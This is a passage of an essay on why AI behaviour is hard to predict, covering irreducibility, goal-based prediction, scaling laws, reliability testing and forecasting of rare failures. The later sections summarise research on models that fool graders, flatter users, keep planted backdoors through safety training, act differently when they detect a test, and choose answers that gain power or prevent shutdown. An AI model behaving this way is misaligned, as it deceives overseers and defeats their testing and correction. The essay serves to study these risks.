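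The proof uses a program similar to Contrary, which did the opposite of what the halting checker predicted. The new program takes another program's text as input, runs that program on that text for a limited number of steps, and gives the opposite answer if the run finishes in time. Computing these answers takes at most the limit plus a little extra for running one program inside another. A program that computed the same answers substantially faster would finish within the limit when run on its own text, so its answer would have to be the opposite of itself, which is impossible.

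Pérez-Acle adapts this proof to his gatekeeper. The checker must now decide whether a program opens the safe within *T* steps. For any checker, he constructs a program that first calls the checker on its own text with the limit *T*. If the checker outputs "permitted", the program opens the safe, and otherwise it does nothing. If the verdict arrives at least a few steps before the limit, it is wrong either way. A checker that is always right must therefore run until the program has too little time left to open the safe, which takes about *T* steps, up to a constant factor on ordinary machines. The program can be very short, since its length grows only with the logarithm of *T*.

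A check made in advance that is substantially faster on every program than running a copy for *T* steps must therefore sometimes make mistakes or decline to answer, as the Linux verifier does when it rejects safe extensions.

Pérez-Acle also built these programs and tried them on eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the program for the full limit was right every time. The other seven, including one that judged programs by their length and one that flipped a coin, were wrong at every limit about the programs written against them. A checker that simulated half the steps failed because the program written against it waited for the verdict and then opened the safe.

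Ordinary programs seldom behave like this. He generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an 8-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, and a 16-step test missed 2.9%. Across the whole collection, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. These figures leave out programs whose safety he couldn't determine.

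He calls the obstacle adversarial rather than typical because of results like these, though they concern only strings of random instructions. Real software is longer and written for a purpose, so we can't assume the figure of 128 steps applies to it. Someone screening programs also can't count on them being typical if the people who write them have a reason to evade the screening.

Tests for whether a program leaks a secret have an error that more time doesn't remove. Pérez-Acle's test compares what a program has published by a certain step when given each of two secrets. However long the test ran, it wrongly rejected up to 0.37% of the programs that kept their secret. These programs publish the same endless sequence with either secret, but at different speeds, so one output is always ahead of the other.

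Zenil and colleagues tried to guess the results of small Turing machines faster than the machines could produce them. They ran every machine with three control states and two symbols on 21 inputs for up to 1,000 steps, then used a program that looks for formulas behind number sequences to fill in the missing outputs, running times and memory use. After some improvements, the program failed on eight of the 1,684 machines they selected, or 0.47%. One of those eight ran for 894,481,409 steps before it stopped.

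A formula that fits the known values may still be wrong about the next one. For one machine in a sample with four control states, the program correctly predicted the running times for the first sixteen inputs, but it predicted 45,925 steps for the seventeenth, and the machine took 43,739. The machine that adds 1 correctly only up to 62 is another example. We can usually make quick guesses about small machines, but we need a run or a proof to know which guesses are right.

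### Is a foreseeable program worth running?

Wolfram argues that useful programs should be irreducible. If people could completely foresee what a program would do, they could write down the answer without running it, so a program worth running must do something they can't foresee. He adds that a program with any unforeseeable behavior tends to have a lot of it, since he thinks nearly all processes that aren't obviously simple are equally sophisticated. He concludes that a complete proof of correctness is "essentially incompatible" with a program's doing anything computationally significant.

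A proof of correctness establishes how a program's output is related to its input without giving the output. Suppose someone writes a fast program for Rule 30 that handles 64 cells at a time. We can easily imagine a proof by induction that the program agrees with the table above in every row. This would be a complete proof of correctness for every *n*, but anyone who wanted to know row one million would still have to run the program. So a program can be provably correct and still worth running and, if Rule 30 is irreducible, it can also be irreducible.

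As Wolfram points out, a search for a proof and a series of tests may both go on forever, but they do so in different cases. Testing one input after another will eventually find an error if there is one and every run stops. A systematic search will eventually find a proof if one exists. Alternating between the two therefore gives an answer in both cases, and fails only if the program is correct and the axioms don't suffice to prove it.

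He also accepts that some things about an irreducible process are predictable, and calls them pockets of computational reducibility. In the Wolfram Institute's *Can AI Solve Science?*, he says that every irreducible process has infinitely many. Rule 30 has one that is easy to find. In each new row, the cell just outside the previous row's left edge has 001 above it, which gives black, so the black edge moves one cell to the left at every step. The next cell has 011 or 010 above it, and both give black. From row 2 onwards, the third cell has 111 or 110 above it, and both give white. We therefore know that row one million begins with black, black, white without computing the rows before it.

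A better test of his general argument is his own three-colour automaton, whose task is to turn a block of *n* coloured cells into a block of 2*n*. The pattern in between looks complicated, and the number of steps before it settles down fluctuates irregularly around 9*n*. From these numbers alone, one couldn't rule out that the pattern grows forever for some large *n*.

Wolfram proves that this never happens, using two facts about the automaton's rule. First, the complicated part of the pattern lies inside a boundary, which he calls a rind, and this boundary either stays in place or moves left, so the pattern can't spread. Second, only two colours occur inside the boundary, and they follow the two-colour automaton Rule 122. The boundary could stop moving for good only if all the cells inside took the colour that corresponds to white in Rule 122. But under that rule, once a black cell appears,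 every later row contains black cells. So the boundary keeps moving until the pattern has settled, and the automaton doubles every input.

The argument works without predicting the individual cells along the way. Wolfram has no such argument for a similar automaton. He ran it up to *n* = 100,000 without finding an error, and still can't be sure that there is none. Both patterns look equally unruly, and the two cases differ in whether somebody has found such an argument.

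Machine learning might help find such pockets. For the Wolfram Institute essay, Wolfram trained a neural network with about 800,000 weights to predict the bottom half of a cellular automaton's pattern from the top half, using 32 million examples. It usually got the simple parts right and the complicated parts only roughly. Once a prediction was slightly off, everything below it got worse. The network had learned some regularities, but there was no guarantee of where they would hold.

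### Ignoring the details

Another way to find something predictable is to look at the system in less detail. In 2004, the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld did this systematically for cellular automata. As Zenil and colleagues explain, they looked for ways to replace several cells with one, a procedure called coarse-graining. Some automata that seem irreducible turned out to have predictable properties at the larger scale.

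Rule 146 is an example one can check by hand. A cell becomes black if the three cells above it are 111, 100 or 001, and white otherwise. Three adjacent cells can all become black only if the five cells above them are all black. If the pattern above the first cell is 100, the second cell's pattern begins with 00 and must be 001, so the third cell's pattern begins with 01, which always gives white. If the first cell's pattern is 001, the second cell's pattern begins with 01, so the second cell is white. The first cell's pattern must therefore be 111. The second cell's pattern then begins with 11 and must also be 111, and the same is true of the third.

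Three adjacent black cells therefore need five in the row above, seven in the row above that, and 2*n* + 3 in the row *n* steps earlier. If we group the cells in threes, call a group black when all its cells are black, and look only at every third step, then a group is black exactly when it and both its neighbours were black three steps earlier. This is Rule 128, which is trivial to predict. To find out whether three particular adjacent cells will all be black after a million steps, we only need to check 2,000,003 cells in the starting row, and we can stop at the first white one. If the starting row has no run of more than nine black cells, then no three adjacent cells will all be black from the fourth step on, though the individual cells may look as disordered as ever.

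Zwirn notes that predictions of this kind leave out the small-scale details, and that some automata, including Rule 30, seem impossible to coarse-grain. Zenil and colleagues add that one must still show that a large-scale prediction holds for every starting row and any number of steps. The short argument above shows this for Rule 146. In other cases, the only evidence may be that the prediction has held so far.

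Large-scale behaviour isn't always easy to predict. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), Mark Bedau calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the system's small-scale rules and external conditions, but only by simulation. Zwirn similarly proposes that the objective part of emergence is computational irreducibility, and that we are surprised only because we can't go through thousands of steps in our heads.

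One of his examples is Langton's ant, which walks on a grid of black and white squares. It turns left on a white square and right on a black one, then changes the square's colour and moves forward. For about 10,000 steps its path looks random. Then it starts repeating a 104-step cycle that takes it away in a straight line. Nobody would guess this from the rules, and people discovered it by running them.

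Zwirn writes that nobody can prove that Langton's ant will repeat its cycle forever. This seems too strong for a grid that starts out white. Once the ant has repeated its cycle a few times and has only untouched white squares ahead of it, the same situation keeps recurring, so the same steps must follow. A simulation of about 10,000 steps and this short argument together establish what the ant will do forever. It is still unknown whether the ant always ends up in such a cycle when the grid starts with a finite pattern of black squares.

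Irreducibility, as Wolfram and Zwirn define it, concerns exact states, such as the colour of every cell in row *n*. Questions about safety usually concern a chosen property, such as whether a program ever deletes a certain file, and most of the exact state may have no bearing on it. Sometimes the property does depend on an exact state. If a program deletes the file when the middle cell of row one million under Rule 30 is black, the only way to find out whether it will do so, as far as anyone knows, is to compute that cell. But a programmer who wants to protect the file can leave out the delete instruction, and then the question is easy to answer even if the program still computes Rule 30.

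## Can behaviour be predicted from a system's goals or from smaller systems?

A programmer can keep a program from deleting anything by leaving out the delete instruction, but a trained neural network's weights contain no such line. There are two indirect ways to try to predict what the network will do before running it. One is to predict its behaviour from what it is trying to achieve and how capable it is. The other is to run smaller systems of the same kind and extend the trend.

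### Characters smarter than their author

An author can't work out exactly what a smarter character would do, because an author who could would be just as smart. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about such a character, a human with amplified intelligence. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, quotes the rejection letter from his editor, John Campbell: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that more and more writers of technically careful science fiction "felt an opaque wall across the future".

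The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses chess to show that one can predict a result without predicting the moves that lead to it. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he says he can't foresee the moves of Garry Kasparov, then the best-known player in the world. He would guess the same move for Kasparov as for a weaker grandmaster, whichever looks best to Yudkowsky himself. His belief that Kasparov is stronger affects only his forecast of the result. He gives a high probability to the huge set of final positions in which Kasparov has won, and a game can prove that forecast wrong.

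His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident of where the car will end up, even without knowing where it started. This kind of prediction gives only the final outcome, whereas the shortcut for Rule 90 gives any row of the pattern, including the intermediate ones.

Arbital sharpens the point with a thought experiment about Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov. Suppose that at each turn you assign a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. Your predictions for the next move are the same for both programs, but you expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. When Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, whereas an unlikely move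 by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Your belief that Deep Blue is good at winning therefore contains information that your move-by-move probabilities leave out.

This inference requires a known goal, enough competence to pursue it, and a known setting. Yudkowsky must know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city. In chess, the setting limits what a program can do. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice can't imagine every move a strong chess program might make, but knows that it won't reach out and knock over the board. An AI agent that sends e-mails and runs programs has no such clear limits on what it can do.

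Competence is also easy to misjudge. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a Go match against a top professional. After the program's second win, Yudkowsky (2016) discussed its apparent habit of winning games that looked even to humans, in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*. After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, he added a note that the loss had at least partly invalidated what he wrote.

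### Unpredictable actions and safe ones

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) claims in *Unpredictability of AI* that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than any human, even if they know its final goals. He gives a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

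The proof applies only to someone who predicts by their own judgement. A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* asks whether we could find Deep Blue's exact moves by carrying out its computations on paper. Given enough time, we could, and we would then play as well as Deep Blue without understanding chess, because we would be running a copy of it. The proof also doesn't rule out predicting some decisions, since anyone can foresee a superintelligence's honest answer to "What is two plus two?". It is separate from irreducibility, which concerns how much work a prediction takes, not how intelligent the predictor is.

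Yampolskiy and Yudkowsky agree about predicting outcomes. Yampolskiy writes that Deep Blue's developers could predict only that it would try to win. He accepts that better-than-random forecasts remain possible, but concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible. His best reason is that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world, and most of them are unsafe or have bad side effects. Yudkowsky's example of the airport passenger illustrates this, because the passenger is sure of arriving but doesn't know whether the driver will jump a red light.

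This is a serious limit on prediction from goals, though it doesn't make safety impossible. If a chess program always chooses from a correct list of legal moves, it will never make an illegal one. Even a poor player can prove this by examining the code that builds the list. So we can know something about all of a system's actions without predicting any of them. Yampolskiy would need a further argument to show that nothing similar can work for an AI in a less orderly setting than chess.

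### Where the goal comes from

Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written its criterion for choosing moves, but nobody writes such a criterion into a language model. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a book-length essay on AI policy, notes that an AI system may get its goals directly from its training objective, but may also form goals only very indirectly related to it.

People therefore infer a trained model's goal mostly from what it does. As Arbital describes the reasoning, if a short description covers the consequences of an agent's past actions, we might guess that this is its goal and expect similar consequences in future. This evidence is a record of past behaviour, like the first 62 outputs of machine 118050142. "Give correct answers" and "give answers that the graders will approve" both fit the record as long as the graders make no mistakes, but they imply different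 behaviour once the system can fool the graders.

Inferring a system's goals from its behaviour is harder if we have to infer its competence from the same behaviour. Someone who loses a chess game may be a weak player who tried to win or a strong one who tried to lose. For a trained model, then, most of the evidence for predictions from goals comes from observation. But a correct guess about the goal also applies to situations in which nobody has watched the system.

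We can sometimes predict a little about a system's behaviour without knowing its goal. Arbital gives the example of finding a giant alien machine that efficiently collects and distributes energy. We could infer that it serves some purpose, because energy is useful for almost any purpose. Yampolskiy similarly expects very different intelligent systems to share intermediate goals. These predictions are too broad to be of much help in judging whether a particular model will delete a particular file.

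### Extending a trend from smaller models

The other method doesn't use goals. Developers train a series of small models, measure them and extrapolate to a large one. They usually measure the loss. To calculate a language model's loss, they take the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual next word in a large text, then average the results. A probability of one half contributes 0.69 and one tenth contributes 2.3, so a lower loss means better predictions.

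A scaling law is a formula that relates the loss to the size of the training effort. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses

*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*,

where *C* is the amount of computation used in training, *b* is a negative number, and *c* is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches.

In an invented example, three training runs use 1, 100 and 10,000 units of computation and end with losses of 3, 2 and 1.5. The first hundredfold increase lowered the loss by 1 and the second by 0.5. If the pattern continues, the next two will lower it by 0.25 and 0.125, so a run with 100 million units will end at 1.125. The matching formula has *a* = 2, *b* ≈ −0.15 and *c* = 1. This forecast assumes that the pattern holds for a run 10,000 times the size of the largest of the three. It also magnifies errors in the measured losses. If the third loss had been 1.52, the forecast would have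 been about 1.18.

OpenAI did this for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. The company fitted the formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and made the forecast shortly after the main run began, without using any partial results from it. The forecast very accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data.

OpenAI also tried to forecast GPT-4's ability to solve HumanEval, a set of small programming problems. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and predicted GPT-4's results from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. The report shows a very accurate forecast for the third-easiest group and describes the others as almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. The forecast used only problems that every model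 had solved at least once, so it couldn't cover those that small models always fail, which is where an entirely new ability would appear.

### Why the average is easier than the behaviour

The loss is an average over an enormous number of predictions, so individual surprises tend to cancel out, and the loss is a very poor guide to any one prediction. If a model's probability for the right word falls a thousandfold at one place in ten million, the average loss rises by less than a millionth. Two models with practically the same loss may therefore behave in opposite ways if that word determines whether an agent deletes a file.

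Training also lowers the loss directly, whereas most behaviours are by-products. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and behave well, which can bring out abilities that were hard to see before. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites studies that found that models with similar amounts of training computation can differ greatly for this reason.

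Many behaviours require several steps to succeed in a row. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model completes each one independently with the same probability. As that probability rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the chance of completing the whole task rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. A researcher who records only finished tasks sees almost no successes and then a sudden jump, though the model's skill at each step improved steadily.

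Researchers argued for several years about how many sudden abilities this explains. In 2022, Wei and colleagues, among others, reported that some abilities were missing in small models and present in large ones, and called them emergent. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that much of the suddenness came from the choice of score. *Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale* (2024) called for tests designed to give results that change predictably with scale. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), carefully chosen scores remove some of the irregularity, though later work found that they don't remove all of it. A smoother score can also give earlier warning. But if the danger lies in completing all ten steps, people still face a sudden increase in danger, whatever caused the jump in the score.

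Some trends also reverse. In a test called Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out. OpenAI's earlier models did worse as they grew, so extrapolating from those results would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 did far better.

### Forecasting particular abilities

More recent work gives little reason to think the HumanEval forecast is typical. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined models from two earlier projects and found that, more often than not, performance on individual tasks followed no predictable law. Some results rose and fell, some had no trend, and others jumped. A law that held in one experimental set-up could fail in another. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a 2025 count by Lourie and colleagues in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably.

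More hopefully, *Prescriptive Scaling* cites evidence that accuracy often follows a simple power law in training computation under controlled conditions. Many researchers now forecast loss from computation, then ability from loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* claims that models with the same perplexity, a measure derived from the loss, have the same abilities, even when nobody can tell in advance what these are. However, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable* found that better perplexity didn't always mean better performance, and that the relation between them changed with the text used for training and for measurement.

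Even if the claim is right, it helps mainly when a model with that perplexity already exists, because one can run that model and observe its behaviour. There is no such model to run when a new model's perplexity is lower than that of any before it.

### Forecasting harmful tendencies

Harmful tendencies don't all change in the same direction as models grow. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), a single-author preprint, collects the reported trends. Larger models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear (sycophancy), but their confidence matched their accuracy better. Within families of models with 7 to 70 billion weights, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) was unrelated to size. Most of these comparisons covered only two to five model sizes.

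Canale proposes measuring how much effort it takes to bring each tendency below a fixed limit, assuming this effort scales as *N*^*α* for a model of size *N*. He tested this on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. For false answers, *α* was −0.05, so a model ten times larger needed slightly less correction. For risky attitudes that the models expressed about themselves, *α* was 0.48, so a model ten times larger needed about three times as much. The results were inconclusive for sycophancy and for a planted backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Training removed the backdoor quickly at every size when the trainer knew the trigger, but at four of the five sizes the backdoor survived safety training that didn't use the trigger.

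The two clearer figures may be too optimistic for larger models, because in both cases the effort grew faster towards the top of the range. Canale proves this must happen whenever the total effort is a sum of power laws with different exponents. Suppose the total is 100*N*^0.5 + *N*^1.5. At *N* = 1, the first term makes up nearly all of it, so the total grows roughly like *N*^0.5. At *N* = 100 the terms are equal, and at *N* = 10,000 the second is a hundred times larger, so the total grows almost like *N*^1.5. Someone who measured only small models would hardly have detected the second term. Canale makes no claim about today's leading models, and his pilot used only one training method per tendency and questions with two possible answers.

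Reading the training data is another way to predict a model's behaviour, but fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) sometimes makes a model misbehave far beyond the subject of those examples. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found, in line with earlier work, that larger models were more susceptible, so a trial on a small model may understate the risk.

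Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested whether anyone could predict such effects before fine-tuning. They assembled more than 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 sets of training data and 16 kinds of failure, and kept the five most capable models for the final test. They measured how often a forecaster gave a higher probability to a case where the failure appeared than to one where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The best leading AI model scored 0.653 when simply asked for a forecast, and models asked about themselves did worse than chance.

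Chen and colleagues' own method scored 0.801. An AI auditor reads the training data and rates how consistently and how broadly it encourages misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula combines these ratings with how often the failure appeared in other fine-tuning runs and how often the model already chose bad answers. On a test set in which half the cases were failures, the method was right 69.7% of the time. It also beat an AI forecaster that could see how weaker models had turned out after the same fine-tuning. Weaker models are still useful as evidence, because Chen and colleagues had fitted their formula to the results of twelve of them.

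The forecasts concern answers to multiple-choice questions, which may be a poor guide to behaviour in conversation. Chen and colleagues used their ratings to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a collection of conversations for training chatbots. In most cases, models trained on the remaining examples chose fewer bad answers, but in an audit of open-ended conversations they behaved little better than models trained on the full collection.

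## How much can testing establish?

Developers can't predict a system's behaviour in much detail from its goals or from smaller systems of the same kind, so they mostly run the finished system and check what it does. In the best-known comment on this practice, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can be used to "show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...".

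Dijkstra was thinking of a computer at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ such multiplications, about 18 quadrillion. Each took some tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of them in its lifetime, but nobody knew in advance which, so all of them had to be right. He concluded that nobody can establish this while treating the circuit as a black box, looking only at its inputs and outputs.

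Dijkstra's claim that testing can never show the absence of bugs is a little too strong. As *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, trying every input proves a function correct if the number of inputs is finite. Dijkstra's example was a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. A thousand modern chips, each doing a billion multiplications a second, would get through every case in five hours. For 64-bit numbers, they would need about 10¹⁹ years.

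The remark also leaves out a more modest claim. People often don't need to know that a system has no faults, only that it seldom fails. If testers draw inputs at random, in the proportions that will occur in use, a series of successful tests puts a limit on the failure rate.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a randomly drawn input with probability *p*. It passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The larger *p* is, the more surprising a clean record would be. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%, so we look for the value of *p* at which

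(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty such series would have no failures. The probability that the rate is below 0.3% also depends on what one had reason to believe before the tests, so it isn't necessarily 95%. If one of the *n* tests fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*.

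Drawing inputs at random can expose faults that testing them in order misses. Machine 118050142 passes every test from 1 to 62, but it goes wrong for at least 1 in 128 long numbers, so testing 382 long numbers drawn at random would expose the fault with a probability of at least 95%.

### Aircraft, cars and chatbots

A common requirement for a system on a civil airliner is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why this isn't excessive. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years from just one of the many systems on board. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the requirement takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

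Self-driving cars have an easier target, because human drivers are much less reliable than airliners. *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), starts from the American figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by this rate gives 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to do this, and would show only that they are no worse than human drivers. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would take nearly 9 billion miles if they were as safe as human drivers. The 95% margin of error on a count of *k* random events is roughly 2/√*k* of the count, so a 20% margin requires about a hundred deaths.

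Suppose a language model answers a billion requests a day, and its developer tests 10,000 typical requests and finds nothing wrong. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 3 in 10,000, so the model could still give 300,000 bad answers a day. If it fails once in a million requests, this test would have a 99% chance of missing the problem, and the public would get about a thousand bad answers a day. To show that the rate is below one bad answer a day, the developer would need 3 billion answers with no failures, all of them checked by people or software.

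How many failures are tolerable depends on how much harm each one could do, so a thousand spelling mistakes a day may not matter, while giving someone instructions that help them make a weapon may be unacceptable even once.

### What can be added to the tests

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no method then available could validate the highest levels of reliability for complex software. Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, reached much the same conclusion that year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a flight system with a target failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for over a million years, on average, before failing. With ten thousand copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and Butler and Finelli doubted that anyone could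 afford more than ten copies.

The number of inputs matters more here than the number of hours. A flight controller handles at least ten inputs a second. If a system received only one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the million years of testing would shrink to 1.3 years. But Butler and Finelli note that slow systems usually take longer to process each input.

Computers have also become much faster and cheaper. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that engineers can now simulate very long tests. They add that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulated environment is accurate and whether the program that checks the results is reliable. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit, though people often reported that they had. How much testing can show depends on the system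 and the available evidence.

Their 1993 paper treats this evidence as something that changes an observer's beliefs. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion at all about the failure rate and then sees the system run for *t*₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will last for a further *t* hours is then

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the odds are even that the system will last another 1,000, and the observer can be 95% confident only about the next 53. An observer who starts with a high opinion of the system can be confident about a much longer period, but most of that confidence predates the test. Someone who needs even odds that a system will last a million hours, and can test it for only a thousand, must be almost that confident before the test begins.

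The developer's record is one possible basis for such a belief. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it will succeed next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that probability is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next product will fall short.

Finding and fixing faults helps less and less, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In one military command system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the time between failures grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair may also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how bad that fault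 could be.

Another idea is to have several teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote. Suppose each of three versions gives a wrong answer once in a million runs. If they fail independently, two of them will fail together in about three runs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli object that this figure comes entirely from the assumption of independence. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every team. Testers also can't establish independence at these levels, because they would have to wait as long for a joint failure as for a failure of the whole system. The same objection applies to using one language model to check another, particularly if both were trained on much the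 same text.

In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini put more weight on the chance that a program has no faults. Careful development makes that more likely, but it provides little evidence of how often a faulty program would fail. Suppose an engineer thinks that a program is equally likely to be perfect or to fail on one input in a thousand. After 3,000 random tests without a failure, the probability that it is faulty drops from 50% to about 5%. The program then has about a 95% chance of never failing, however long it is used. The rule of three can't support a claim about unlimited use. But the calculation depends on knowing that a faulty version would fail as often as once in a thousand inputs.

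For very simple systems, a finite number of tests can establish what the system will always do. If Wolfram's survey of Turing machines with four control states is right, any of them that correctly adds 1 to every number up to 63 will do so for every larger number too, so 63 tests amount to a proof. The proof relies on knowing that the machine has only four states, which is what Dijkstra meant by taking the structure of a mechanism into account. Nobody has a comparable result for a large neural network.

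### Where the assumptions fail for AI agents

The rule of three assumes that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in use, that the tests are independent, and that the system doesn't change. All three assumptions are harder to meet with AI agents.

A company can test a model on a random sample of the requests people make today. But people find new uses for a model once they know what it can do, and some deliberately search for requests that make it misbehave. A request that would come up by chance once in a trillion times can become common once somebody posts it online. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton says the main reason to care about minute probabilities is that they can rise a great deal when the inputs change. An agent's own actions also shape its later inputs, so some of those will be new too.

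Random selection of tests can miss failures even for fixed inputs. Wolfram notes that testers generate random numbers with an algorithm, which may never produce the kind of sequence that makes a program fail.

Tests are not independent when they resemble one another. Ten thousand prompts made by changing the names in a hundred templates may carry little more information than a hundred prompts. Failures in use are not independent either, because all copies of an agent have the same weights and therefore the same weaknesses. If a popular website changes its layout in a way that confuses one copy, it will probably confuse thousands at about the same time. The average failure rate may match the test results, but the failures arrive together, when there may be nobody free to deal with them.

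Developers regularly retrain their models, rewrite the standing instructions and connect new tools. An agent that keeps notes from one task to the next also changes on its own. Strictly speaking, every change resets the number of tests, *n*, to zero, unless someone has a good argument that it can't affect the behaviour in question. Without such an argument, a developer who updates an agent every month can collect at most a month of evidence about the current version.

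The calculation also holds only if the testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, and more tests of the same kind don't help with that.

These difficulties are related to the problem of induction, which David Hume described in the eighteenth century. He argued that no number of past observations proves anything about the future unless we assume that the future will resemble the past, and that experience can't justify this assumption without circular reasoning. Random sampling avoids part of the problem. If we draw balls fairly from an urn with fixed contents, the way we drew them lets us infer something about the rest without assuming that they resemble the ones we've seen. But we can't draw a fair sample of next year's requests, because they haven't been made yet. Wolfram thinks that induction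 works in physics because physicists look for the regular parts of nature, and that it is much less reliable for programs. He has often seen a pattern hold for thousands of cases, and occasionally for trillions, before it broke.

### Forecasting the rare failure

A test usually records only whether the model misbehaved. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each query by estimating the probability that the model's answer would show the unwanted behaviour. They can often calculate this from the probabilities the model gives to each word. Otherwise, they sample many answers and count how many show the behaviour. Even a query that the model nearly always refuses may have a small chance of producing it.

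In a large collection of queries, most of the danger often comes from the few with the highest probabilities, so Jones and colleagues ask how high these get as the collection grows. Let *Q*(*n*) be the level such that only one query in *n* has a probability that high or higher. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, suggests that −log *Q*(*n*) should shrink like a power of *n* once *n* is large. If so, plotting −log(−log *Q*(*n*)) against log *n* gives a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it to larger *n*.

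Suppose, for example, that one query in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁸ of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved as the number of queries grew tenfold. If this pattern continues, the worst query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 10⁻², and the worst in 100,000 about 10⁻¹. A tester who ran each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly not have seen the behaviour.

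In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances, meant to elicit instructions for making it. They then used a small set of queries to forecast the highest probability that any single query in a larger set would elicit such instructions. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, the result was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all combinations of set sizes and models, it was that close in 72% of cases. Forecasts that are too low are the worrying kind, because they make a model seem safer than it is. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the most dangerous ones.

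They also gave the model harmless-looking instructions, such as to act as a sales assistant, and forecast how likely it would be to choose answers that increased its own power or prevented a shutdown. These forecasts were also accurate, with an average error of 5 percentage points, but like the earlier ones, they cover only answers to multiple-choice questions.

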